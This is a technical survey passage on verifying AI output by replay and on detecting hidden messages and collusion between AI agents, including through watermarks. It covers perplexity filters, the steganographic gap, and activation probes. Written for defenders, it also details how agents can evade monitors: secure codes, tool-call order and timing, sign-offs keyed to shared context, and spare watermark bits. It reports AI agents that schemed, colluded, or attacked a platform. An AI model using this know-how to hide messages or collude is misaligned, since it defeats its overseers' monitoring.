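To replay a message, an operator needs the exact sampling code and the model's complete context, including system instructions, documents, tool results and messages from other agents. For example, some programs skip the random draw when only one token remains after the top-p cut-off. If the verifier draws a number there anyway, its later draws will not match the original ones, and unaltered text will look tampered with. If the provider watermarks the text, the verifier also needs the watermark key.

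The operator should keep these records where neither the agents nor the server that runs the model can change them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record on several independent systems, which would reveal later changes. The records contain everything that users and agents wrote, so the operator also has to restrict who can read them.

Speculative decoding complicates the check. Many services speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. The verifier needs to know which tokens the large model replaced, and may have to run both models. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested replay with speculative decoding.

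Only somebody with the model's weights can replay its output. Operators who run an open-weight model can do this themselves, but for a closed model the provider has to do it. Customers of a service that runs an open-weight model can check its replies at temperature 0 without a seed, because the expected token is the most probable one. But a dishonest service could behave properly at temperature 0 and cheat at other settings.

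Since reading is three to ten times as fast as writing, replaying all replies takes between a tenth and a third of the computing time needed to write them, plus the time to reread the prompts. Operators can reduce this computing time by replaying all messages between agents but only a random sample of other traffic. They can also hold each message until it passes the check and generate a new reply if it fails. This stops a detected signal from reaching the recipient but delays every message.

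### Towards exact replay

Honest text is harder to verify when it is generated on one type of hardware and checked on another. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with text from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using two types of processor, 1% of honest tokens had a gap of at least 0.61. On matching processors, 99.9% had a gap of 0.01 or less. A verifier that must tolerate the larger gaps can't reliably recognise a swap like "that" for "the", so the operator should use the same hardware and software to generate and check text.

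Ideally, the two runs would produce exactly the same numbers. A tampered sampler would then have no residual entropy to use, and any mismatched token would be evidence of tampering or a fault. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines' method for making output repeatable initially added about 61.5% overhead, which the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced to about 34%.

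Consistent calculations are slower because processors can no longer adapt the order of their operations to the number of requests in a batch. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of the slowdown to matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. It proposes padding batches so that the faster standard calculations give consistent results. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for consistent results could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating tokens quickly and then, only for requests that need consistent results, checking them with a consistent calculation and redoing any that differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using consistent calculations throughout the model with minimal loss of speed.

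Existing "deterministic" settings don't always give exact results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores a model computed while writing a text with those it computed while reading the same text, which must match for replay verification to work. The table shows how many of 384 comparisons agreed in every bit. Where there are two figures, the first is for the FlashAttention 3 version of the attention software and the second for the Triton version.

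| Program and setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 384 and 384 | 5 and 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 384 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

A low figure in the table means that an operator can't treat every mismatch as tampering. Most tokens could still pass a replay, because a difference in the scores usually doesn't change the chosen token. Operators should run this test on their exact combination of model, software and hardware before relying on exact matches.

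Qin and colleagues built Vosti to meet a formal definition of deterministic output and used computer-checked proofs to verify that it does. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant settings, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic settings or either program's default settings. The guarantee applies to one fixed configuration, so it doesn't cover a server and a verifier with different processors.

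Operators who can't get exact results can still reduce the residual entropy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server choose among nearly tied tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording which requests the server processed together and how it divided the work among processors, so that a verifier can reproduce the rounding errors on identical hardware.

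## Monitoring text and behaviour for hidden messages

Replay verification can show that the approved model wrote a message, but not whether the wording depends on a secret. To check, a monitor can search the text for signs of a code, or test whether the message helps its recipient more than the visible words explain. Searching the text is easier, but a good enough code is undetectable there. Testing the recipient's behaviour can reveal even a perfectly hidden message, provided the monitor tests a decision that the hidden message helps the recipient make.

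### Perplexity filters, classifiers and judges

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts unusually badly. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. Text with no hidden message from the two-token source with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits and a perplexity of 1.38. If a sender shifts the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 to hide more data, the average surprisal under the original probabilities rises to 0.79 bits and the perplexity to 1.72. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) describes the assumption behind such checks, which is that low perplexity means text fits normal language and high perplexity could expose a hidden message.

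*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) argues that if someone rewrites a text to carry a payload but keeps its meaning, the shortest description of the new text must also account for the payload. It uses perplexity as a practical stand-in for that extra complexity. In a 300-sample test, a perplexity-based measure called the Binoculars score separated texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones, with a p-value below one in a million.

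Such a p-value shows that the averages differ, but a filter could still miss most hidden messages. With two groups of 150 texts, for example, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations is enough to reach that p-value, yet a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 4% of the messages. The argument also compares a rewritten text with its original, but a sender who writes a new text can use the payload in place of the sampler's random choices, which adds no complexity. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can hide large payloads while its perplexity and KL divergence stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

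A classifier learns from labelled examples of ordinary text and text with hidden messages. It relies on future messages resembling those examples, so a new code or subject can defeat it. Even examples of the right code may contain no pattern to learn. When Yan and Murawaki fine-tuned two standard language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise text from their provably secure scheme, both were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

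Operators can also ask a language model to judge whether a message looks suspicious. This requires no examples, but it assumes that hidden content looks odd. Anwar and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong, because a coded message can read normally and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training. They cite unusual wording in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which could be either coded or harmless.

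### The limit on every text test

Perplexity, a classifier's output and a judge's suspicion rating are all scores calculated from the text. With a perfectly secure scheme, texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary texts, so any such score has the same distribution too. A test that flags 1% of ordinary texts will therefore flag 1% of those with hidden messages, however capable the judge is.

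For imperfect schemes, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* gives the corresponding bound:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts. By Pinsker's inequality, a sender can hold every test within 5 percentage points of chance by keeping the KL divergence of everything the monitor sees below about 0.007 bits. The guaranteed limit on the monitor's advantage is lower if it sees only part of the traffic. If the messages are independent and it sees a quarter of them, the divergence is a quarter as large and the limit is halved.

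The limit applies only to monitors without the key, since anyone with the key can decode the message. It also assumes an ideal scheme, and software that rounds probabilities departs slightly from the ideal. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites research on detecting the artefacts of this rounding in schemes that claim provable security. Text filters are still worth running against careless senders because they take little compute, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a careful sender has hidden nothing.

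### The steganographic gap

A hidden message is useful only if it changes what the recipient does. Anwar and colleagues use this fact to detect messages that no text test can find. They give the same decision to a *receiver*, the agent that may have the code, and a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have it. Each makes the decision with and without the message, and the auditor scores the results against the correct answer.

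If R₁ and R₀ are the receiver's scores with and without the message, and S₁ and S₀ are the sentinel's, the steganographic gap is

gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Suppose the decision is to guess whether a client would accept a high price, which only the sending agent is supposed to know.

| | Correct without the message | Correct with the message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
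| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the message's help is available only to the receiver. Subtracting each model's score without the message corrects for any difference in the models' ability at the task.

An auditor needs to test enough messages to trust the result. With 100 messages, each of the four accuracies has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the gap's standard error can reach 10 points if the errors are independent. With 1,000 messages, it is about 3 points at most.

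The gap is largest for schemes that defeat text monitors. Anwar and colleagues show this for the task of identifying which texts contain hidden messages when half of them do. A receiver with the key improves its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The best possible sentinel gains 50 percentage points times the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. If the distance is 0.19, the sentinel gains 9.5 points and the normalised gap is 0.81. Against a perfectly secure scheme, the sentinel gains nothing and the normalised gap is 1.

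The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on its length, so a single bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap, while a long but irrelevant payload produces none. This makes the gap a suitable measure for an operator worried about price collusion, which needs only a few bits.

### Experiments with the gap

Current models have only limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues planted codes and checked whether the gap changed as a result. In these tests, the same model wrote and received the reasoning.

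| Test | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no words encoded | 58.4 points | 59.4 points | −1.0 |
| School mathematics, half of the words encoded | 58.8 points | 34.9 points | 23.9 |
| School mathematics, all words encoded | 59.2 points | 0 points | 59.2 |
| Coin flips with codewords | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 47.7 |
| Coin flips, after a trained paraphraser | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 3.1 |
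| Secret in a program, GPT-4.1 as sentinel | 86.7 points | 77.7 points | 9.0 |
| Secret in a program, GPT-5 as sentinel | 86.7 points | 30.3 points | 56.3 |

For the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning and then used it to answer. The sentinel, another copy of the same model, received a version of that reasoning with some of the words encoded by a simple letter-shifting cipher. The gap grew smoothly with the share of encoded words.

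In the coin-flip test, a model learned through reinforcement learning to track a series of flips in codewords, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A sentinel without the codewords gained almost nothing from this reasoning. A sentinel that had only "Sun" and "Moon" gained much more, and the normalised gap fell from 0.92 to 0.29.

In the third test, GPT-4.1 wrote programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had taught the model to encode its reasoning with a cipher, and the auditing task was to recover the secret input from that reasoning.

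The trained paraphraser in the table was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its reinforcement learning reward favoured shrinking the gap and penalised changes to the receiver's answer. It cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06, whereas a paraphraser trained without the gap reward left it at 0.91. The receiver's gain hardly changed, but the sentinel's rose from 3.5 to 48 points, because the paraphraser had translated the code into plain language instead of removing it. An operator could use this approach to read what agents tell each other, but would need a different reward to block a secret.

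Anwar and colleagues also tested six codes in summaries of loan applications. They fine-tuned a model to signal the applicant's nationality through features such as upper-case headings, the choice between "job" and "employment", or a negative view of the same facts. In this artificial data, nationality determined the correct decision, while the financial details predicted it only about 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model decided correctly from the coded summaries every time, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries did so 48% to 74% of the time. These gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points exposed all six codes.

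An aggressive paraphraser reduced the gap to 13 points or less for the four codes in formatting and wording, but gaps of 42 and 30 points remained for the two codes in content. It also damaged relevant facts in 16% of the summaries it rewrote, in one case by turning a year's expenses into a month's. An operator can therefore directly check whether the paraphraser works by measuring the gap before and after paraphrasing.

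### Choosing the task and the sentinel

The same text can have a large gap between receiver and sentinel for one decision and almost none for another. The letter-shifting cipher leaves digits unchanged. When Anwar and colleagues left the calculations in numerals, the gap in solving mathematics problems from fully encoded reasoning was only 0.7 points. The gap was 44.8 points when the task was to notice whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. An auditor should therefore test several decisions, chosen to reflect the specific harms the operator fears.

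Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of auditing tasks, some hidden message leaves the gap at zero on all of them. They also prove that a message can be useless during the audit but useful in normal use if the audit leaves out something that both agents would otherwise know. Suppose both agents normally see an order number, equally likely to be odd or even. The sender codes the client's answer as odd for yes and even for no, then signs off with "Regards" if the code matches the order number and "Sincerely" if it doesn't. A recipient that knows this rule can work out the answer with certainty in normal use, but learns nothing about it from the sign-off in an audit without the order number. The audit therefore has to give the recipient everything it will know when it acts, including its stored memory.

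A sentinel that is too weak, or unfamiliar with a style, can distort the result in either direction. On unencoded mathematics, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced a gap of −19 points because it started from a lower score and had more to gain. In the loan test with upper-case headings, the sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding. About a third of the 52-point gap was therefore due to style. More capable models aren't always better sentinels. GPT-5 recovered far fewer secrets than GPT-4.1, perhaps because GPT-4.1 shared habits with the model that wrote the code, or because GPT-5 had stricter safeguards. A gap that persists with several capable sentinels from different model families is better evidence than a gap with one.

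A receiver that suspects an audit could also perform badly on purpose. To avoid standing out, it would have to match the sentinel's performance, which is harder if the auditor keeps the sentinel's identity secret. The method also does not detect codes that everyone can read. In another loan test, a model learned to signal its decision through the tone of a summary, but the sentinel could read the tone too, and the receiver and sentinel both reached 88% accuracy.

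The method also requires the operator to run the receiving agent in a safe test environment, on decisions with known correct answers. Anwar and colleagues tested planted codes, not ones that agents had developed in normal use, and didn't measure how often honest pairs of agents would exceed a given threshold.

### Detecting collusion in groups

In a larger group, the monitor may not know which agents are sending and which are receiving. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, an August 2026 paper by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, proposes a detector for agents that belong to different companies, where nobody can inspect all of the models. It combines five kinds of evidence:

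- whether an agent's messages predict outcomes, such as who wins an auction, over many runs
- whether the pattern disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
- whether the wording differs from that of honest agents in the same setting
- whether the timing of messages is unusually regular or varied
- whether the order and content of tool calls follow a pattern

The detector's threshold is set using honest runs, with a target false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. In the planned experiments, agents colluding in simulated auctions, peer reviews and code reviews would revise their code for up to eight rounds to evade the detector. The paper labels all its detection rates "illustrative placeholders" for experiments still to come, so they aren't evidence that the design works, though an operator can still borrow it.

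Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured detection in groups. Committees of three to eight agents, all instances of Qwen3-14B, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 discussions, some members had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence didn't support. Another 1,900 discussions had no collusion, though some included members who received the same instructions and refused.

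At a false-positive rate of 1%, two text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of the attempts before the vote, and two language model judges caught 10% and 25%. Reading the messages more closely would not have helped much, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. It caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which no colluder had publicly argued for the target.

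Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The strongest one did far better, catching 86% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate and 70% at 0.1%. But it mostly detected the secret instructions, not the decision to follow them. It ranked colluders above refusers nearly 100% of the time when the instructions were in the context, but only 61% of the time when they were removed, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on agents that had the same instructions but chose for themselves whether to join caught only 45% of attempts.

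The strongest published result on hidden messages comes from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which reports that one activation-based method caught every case of steganographic collusion at a 1% false-positive rate, although detection was insufficient for other kinds of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman note that every colluder in that benchmark had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. That would still be useful if an attacker had slipped an instruction into an agent's input, but it adds little for an operator who can read all the prompts. Probes also need access to every agent's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

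### Collusion that entropy bounds miss

An observer can't use an entropy bound to determine whether the information in a text is legitimate. For example, an agent reviewing a paper can start with a strength or a weakness, and both may be true. This choice contributes at most one bit to the observer's entropy, whether or not the reviewer is honest.

Agents can find partners through such ordinary remarks. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) had groups of three, five or seven agents work on a payment system in a shared chat, with two schemers in each group. Neither knew who the other was, and both had to name each other within 15 rounds. Without advice on how to signal, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70%, 43% and 37% of trials as group size increased, compared with 25%, 6% and 3% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without advice, but Sonnet succeeded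 in 60% to 90% of trials with it.

The schemers repeated distinctive terms, kept returning to one topic or proposed arrangements that needed two people. They took an interested reply as a sign of a partner. At a false-positive rate of 5% per ordinary agent, nine monitor set-ups caught between 17% and 45% of Gemini's successful unprompted exchanges. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to different standards of proof, because a hint can be clear enough for a partner to act on but too weak for a monitor to justify an accusation.

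Entropy limits cannot prevent collusion that needs no message. Kaushik and colleagues cite research by Calvano and others in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by reacting to one another. Reading agents' explanations may not reveal collusion either. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* found that an agent stated a collusive reason in only two of 229 episodes where agents colluded without being instructed to. It leaves open whether the other episodes were deliberate or the result of poor judgement.

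Agents can also hide bits in their behaviour, which a measurement of the text misses. An agent that makes five database lookups whose order doesn't matter can choose among 120 orders, enough to carry 6.9 bits. Choosing among four recognisable delays before replying carries two more. Software between the agents can remove much of this capacity by sorting the lookups and releasing messages at fixed times. Agents that keep a memory can also spread a signal over many sessions, so the monitor should link each agent's records across sessions.

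The amount of information agents can pass through shared files is harder to bound, because agents don't need to hide messages in a place nobody checks. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluation group METR. An operator should therefore list every place that two agents can both reach, including memory, tools and test servers, before calculating how much information their messages could carry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that a control on one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another.

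### False alarms when collusion is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but honest conversations usually far outnumber collusive ones. If a share p of conversations involves collusion, and a monitor has a detection rate r and a false-positive rate f, the share of its alerts that are correct is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose an operator checks 100,000 conversations, of which 100 involve collusion and 99,900 are honest. The table applies Mohsin and Rahman's detection rates to these conversations and adds a text test against a perfectly secure code.

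| Monitor | False-positive rate | Cases caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model judge | 1% | 25 | 999 | 2.4% |
| Probe trained on agents' choices | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| Strongest probe | 1% | 86 | 999 | 7.9% |
| Strongest probe | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Any text test against a perfectly secure code | 1% | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

If collusion is rare, more than nine in ten alerts would be false even with the strongest probe at a 1% false-positive rate. If collusion occurred in a tenth of conversations, about nine in ten of the same probe's alerts would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% helps a great deal, but an operator needs thousands of honest conversations to set that threshold. Mohsin and Rahman had 3,894, and at 0.1% only about four of them could raise an alarm.

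The false-positive rate may also rise in use. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee discussions and code reviews, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At 4%, the strongest probe's 86 correct alerts would come with about 4,000 false ones. Operators should also check whether a stated rate is per agent or per conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one agent in 23% of conversations between five honest agents.

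A second, different test can make the alerts usable. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical tests that take little compute and measuring the steganographic gap only in cases that need a closer look. Suppose the second test catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the cases without a hidden message. Of the strongest probe's 1,085 alerts, it would keep about 69 real cases and 10 false alarms, so 87% of the remaining alerts would be correct. This calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the same harmless oddity triggers both, more false alarms will remain, so the operator should measure how often both tests flag traffic without hidden messages before anyone acts on an alert.

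## Keeping a watermark while limiting covert channels

A provider can keep a reliable watermark and still limit covert channels, but cutting entropy alone won't achieve both. A distortion-free watermark with a false-positive rate of one in a million needs about 20 bits of entropy, while a covert message that picks one of eight prices needs only 3. In a 500-token reply, the watermark becomes unreliable below about 0.04 bits of entropy per token, but the message still fits down to 0.006. Between those rates, the provider loses the watermark without preventing collusion on price.

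An operator can keep a watermark and still limit covert channels if it controls who uses the entropy. A trusted machine can make the random draws for public text, and strict formats can limit what agents tell each other.

### One budget for the watermark and the hidden message

Li and colleagues proved that naming a user and carrying a payload draw on the same total. Suppose a biased watermark may change the text's distribution by at most D bits of KL divergence per token. Apart from lower-order terms, a mark that names one of N users and carries b more bits in n tokens must satisfy

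log₂ N + b ≤ nD

With 500 tokens and a D of 0.1 bits per token, the total is 50 bits. Identifying one of a million users takes 20 bits, which leaves at most 30 for the payload. Real schemes carry less, and in the paper's binary example the capacity per token was only about a quarter of D. For a distortion-free watermark, the maximum is the text's entropy, nh.

Li and colleagues suggest that the same accounting should apply to steganography, but they don't consider a text that contains both a watermark and an unrelated hidden message. The following extension is not in their paper, though it uses the same chain rule for mutual information. Let W be what the watermark carries, M an independent hidden message, K the keys that their readers hold, and V the visible prompt and the model. Then

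I(W; X | V, K) + I(M; X | V, K) ≤ I(W, M; X | V, K) ≤ H(X | V)

The left-hand inequality holds because W and M are independent, so information about one is not also information about the other. The right-hand inequality holds because the text X can't carry more information than its entropy. The watermark's bits and the hidden bits together therefore can't exceed the entropy of the text for the observer.

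An ordinary watermark does little to limit a covert channel. A plain watermark doesn't identify anyone, so for detection W stands for the key's random numbers. By Lattimore's argument, the text must share about 20 bits with these numbers for the test to be reliable. If the text has 400 bits of entropy, that leaves up to 380 for a hidden message. If the watermark also encodes a user's identity and a 64-bit payload, almost 300 bits remain.

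Watermarks use entropy less efficiently than covert messages. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the best watermarks whose detector has only a short key embed about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of surprisal. Steganography comes much closer to the entropy limit, partly because it relies on nobody editing the text.

But a watermark can also use all of the available entropy. In Li and colleagues' attribution scheme, the key determines every token, so the text shares all of its entropy with the key. If the sampler follows the key, the inequality then leaves no entropy for an independent hidden message.

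### Two watermarks in one text

*Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when one model rewrites another's watermarked text and adds its own mark. The tests used Llama-2-13B, now an old model, and passages of at most 128 tokens. All the marks worked by changing token scores. The table shows the results for text marked with a weak green list and then rewritten with either no mark or a second weak mark.

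| Second step | Original mark detected | Second mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| Rewrite without a mark | 71.7% | – |
| Rewrite with another green list | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Rewrite with one fixed green list for all positions | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Rewrite with a mark based on meaning | 3.4% | 90.1% |

Rewriting alone weakened the original mark by 28 percentage points, and adding the second mark weakened it by another 19 to 68. Luo and colleagues found that the two marks generally interfere with each other, leaving one strong and the other weak.

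The marks interfere because the second model replaces tokens that were evidence for the original mark, and its own biases make the new tokens less likely to be on the original green lists. A shortage of entropy is probably not the cause. At the 2.5 bits per token measured for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 128 tokens have about 320 bits, enough for both marks in principle.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) confirms that image watermarks also interfere with one another, although earlier research had found that several can often share an image with little loss of quality. A provider that wants two signals in a text should therefore design them together, as *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) does. In a chain of agents, only the last model to write the text should add a mark.

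### What each defence does to the watermark

The table compares the effects of the main defences. The temperature figures are for 100 tokens from the two-token source with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The format is the stock form with 1,000 possible messages, and the replay figure assumes a 500-token message with two choices at 2% of positions.

| Defence | Watermark | Tampered sampler | Model whose wording depends on a secret |
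|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | Detectable share falls from 99.98% to at most 13% | Limit falls from 47 bits to 9.5 | No reduction, and the signal can get clearer |
| Fixed format | Too little entropy for a reliable mark | Under 10 bits per message | Under 10 bits, and fewer if software checks the fields |
| Full paraphrase | Common token marks detected in 7–11% of texts | Removes most codes in wording | Removes most codes in wording, but not codes in content |
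| Replay | No effect | About 10 bits per message | No effect |
| Testing the recipient's decisions | No effect | Can reveal a message that helps with a tested decision | Can reveal a message that helps with a tested decision |

Lowering the temperature damages the watermark the most relative to how much it limits covert channels. It removes most of the watermark without closing either kind of covert channel. The damage is also permanent, because a later program can't add a distortion-free watermark to text that has no randomness left.

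Paraphrasing damages an existing token watermark as much as it damages a covert channel, but the provider can have the paraphrasing model add a new watermark as it writes. A fixed format rules out a watermark, but internal messages seldom need one.

Replay and behavioural tests don't change the text, so they are the natural choice for replies that need a watermark. They complement each other because replay catches even a few tokens from a tampered sampler, whether or not those tokens help anyone, while a behavioural test can expose an approved model that signals a secret.

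### One key for detection and replay

The Gumbel watermark chooses each token with random numbers that come from a key. Someone who also knows the model's probabilities can work out exactly which token the key should have selected. The same key therefore supports two checks:

| | Detection | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The text and the key | The text, the key, the model and its full context |
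| What the check establishes | The text as a whole fits the key | Each token is the one that the key selects |
| Evidence of tampering | A weaker score than expected | Individual tokens that the key did not select |

*PIVOT* (2026), a watermark that carries a payload, shows how two parties can reproduce the same draws. Its key determines a random number and a secret ranking of the vocabulary at every position. Only the sampler and an authorised verifier can compute them.

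Suppose a sender tampers with the sampler to hide three bits in text where each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24, which gives an entropy of 0.8 bits. In theory, the sender needs to control only four tokens. Each would differ from the key's choice 37% of the time, so a replay would find at least one wrong token in 84% of cases. The sender can lower this risk by using only near-ties, where rounding errors could explain a different token, but near-ties are rare.

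Some watermarks, such as green lists and SynthID-Text, leave random draws that the watermark key doesn't determine, so a verifier needs a separate seed for those draws as well as the key.

The undetectable watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir leaves more room for a covert channel. Zamir (2024) explains in *Excuse me, sir?* that the program starts each reply with truly random draws and switches to the watermark key only when the text's surprisal has reached a set level. If that level is 128 bits, the opening takes about 160 tokens at 0.8 bits per token. A tampered sampler could use the opening to send an entire 128-bit encryption key, so a trusted machine should supply and record the opening's random numbers too.

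The opening is random because otherwise the key alone would fix every draw, and the same prompt would always produce the same reply. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) identifies a general trade-off among the quality of marked text, the variety of the model's outputs and the strength of the watermark.

A provider can restore variety by combining the key with a fresh number for each reply. The trusted machine, not the server, has to choose that number, as with replay seeds. Fresh numbers also make detection harder when the text comes without a record of its number. Checking a text against a million recorded numbers requires about 20 extra bits of surprisal to keep the same false-positive rate, as does identifying one user among a million.

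Two recent systems use keyed draws to check the sampler itself. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a service commits to a fixed sampling rule whose random numbers come from a key. The rule chooses a group of tokens before it chooses a token, because the check required a lot of computation when every token in the vocabulary needed its own keyed number. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) similarly uses a key to determine the random noise from which a robot's model generates actions. The owner later estimates that noise from the robot's commands to see whether a service is running the keyed sampler.

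A keyed sampler still can't ensure that the model is free of backdoors. *FlashProve-Next* excludes backdoored models from its guarantee and cites research showing that a poisoned model can turn harmless rounding differences into different outputs. Such a model could create extra near-ties for a tampered sampler to use.

Outside verifiers also need to know exactly how the provider samples. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that services running open models adopt a common sampling algorithm, because otherwise a verifier has to write a separate check for each provider. A watermark adds to that algorithm, so the provider would have to share it with a trusted verifier too.

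### Does a secret weaken the watermark?

The watermark key does not affect tokens chosen to encode a secret, so a model that hides a message in its wording weakens its own watermark. In principle, an auditor could find covert messages by looking for weak watermarks, but this method fails for short messages.

Zamir gives a score that makes the watermark's effect easy to calculate. When every token is a choice between two options, each token in unmarked text adds a random amount to the score, averaging 1. Watermarking raises the expected total by ln 2 (about 0.69) times the text's sampling entropy in bits. A 500-token text at 0.8 bits per token has 400 bits of sampling entropy, so the watermark adds about 277 to the score on average. The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of at least 22.

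If a secret determines some of the choices, the observer's entropy can stay at 400 bits while the sampling entropy falls by the number of covert bits. The last column of the table gives the number of texts an auditor would need for a 50% chance of detecting the drop, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

| Covert bits in each text | Expected drop in score | Drop in standard deviations | Texts needed |
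|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 2,600 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.6 | 59 |
| 128 | 89 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 200 | 139 | 6.2 | 1 |

An auditor would soon notice an agent that hides an encryption key in every message, but an agent that signals one of eight prices uses only three bits and would be harder to detect. Even the figure of 2,600 texts is optimistic, because it assumes that the auditor knows the average entropy of honest replies exactly. Three bits are less than 1% of 400 bits, and the entropy of ordinary replies varies far more than that from one prompt to the next.

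A weak watermark can also have an innocent cause. An agent that openly reports a confidential stock figure has less freedom in its wording because the figure determines some of the tokens. Replay doesn't distinguish this from collusion, since the trusted copy reads the same secret. A low watermark score is therefore a reason to test whether the wording changes with the secret, but it isn't evidence of collusion by itself.

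### Watermarks that leak information

The method that adds a watermark can also hide a message. Zamir extended the undetectable watermark so that its random numbers depend on the next part of the message as well as on the key. Software with the key tests which message fits the text, and an error-correcting code repairs mistakes. The hidden message is as undetectable as the original watermark.

In one demonstration, Llama 2 wrote an email for a student to send anonymously, asking a professor for an easier exam. The email secretly contained the student's initials, encoded in 10 bits. With GPT-2, the method hid an average of about 18 bits in 100 tokens. This is only about 3% of the entropy usually measured for GPT-2, but the reader didn't need the model or the prompt to recover the hidden bits, and Zamir had not tried to optimise the rate.

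*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a reader loses by not knowing the model's probabilities. In its example, every token is an even choice between two words, but the reader doesn't know which two. If the key divides the vocabulary into halves, the two words fall into different halves about half of the time, and only then can the choice between them carry a bit. The scheme therefore carries 0.5 bits per token, although each token has 1 bit of entropy. It also uses 0.5 bits of secret key per token to hide the payload from everyone else. The calculation assumes that the program can see the probabilities for a whole block of text in advance, as some diffusion models allow.

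*The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) describes the corresponding risk for models that produce images. A provider could build in a watermark that records private details from the user's conversation, or an attacker could add one to an open model and redistribute the model. Even if the conversation were encrypted, anyone who knew the watermark's code could read the details once the user posted the image. The model could still behave normally and do well on benchmarks.

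An auditor should therefore check what a watermark's payload contains. Suppose a provider uses a 64-bit payload to record which of a million users made the request (20 bits) and in which second of the year (25 bits). The other 19 bits could covertly encode six choices, each among eight prices. The provider should set these spare bits to a fixed value, and the auditor should decode a sample of replies and compare every bit with the request log.

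Zamir points out that any watermark can send a message if the sender has several keys and picks one to match the message. If a provider has a million user keys, a compromised server could send about 20 bits per reply by choosing which user's key marks the text. The mark would look valid, and a replay with that key would pass. The verifier should look up the correct key from the account that made the request rather than accept any registered key that fits.

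Cryptography can reduce the number of people who have to hold the secret keys:

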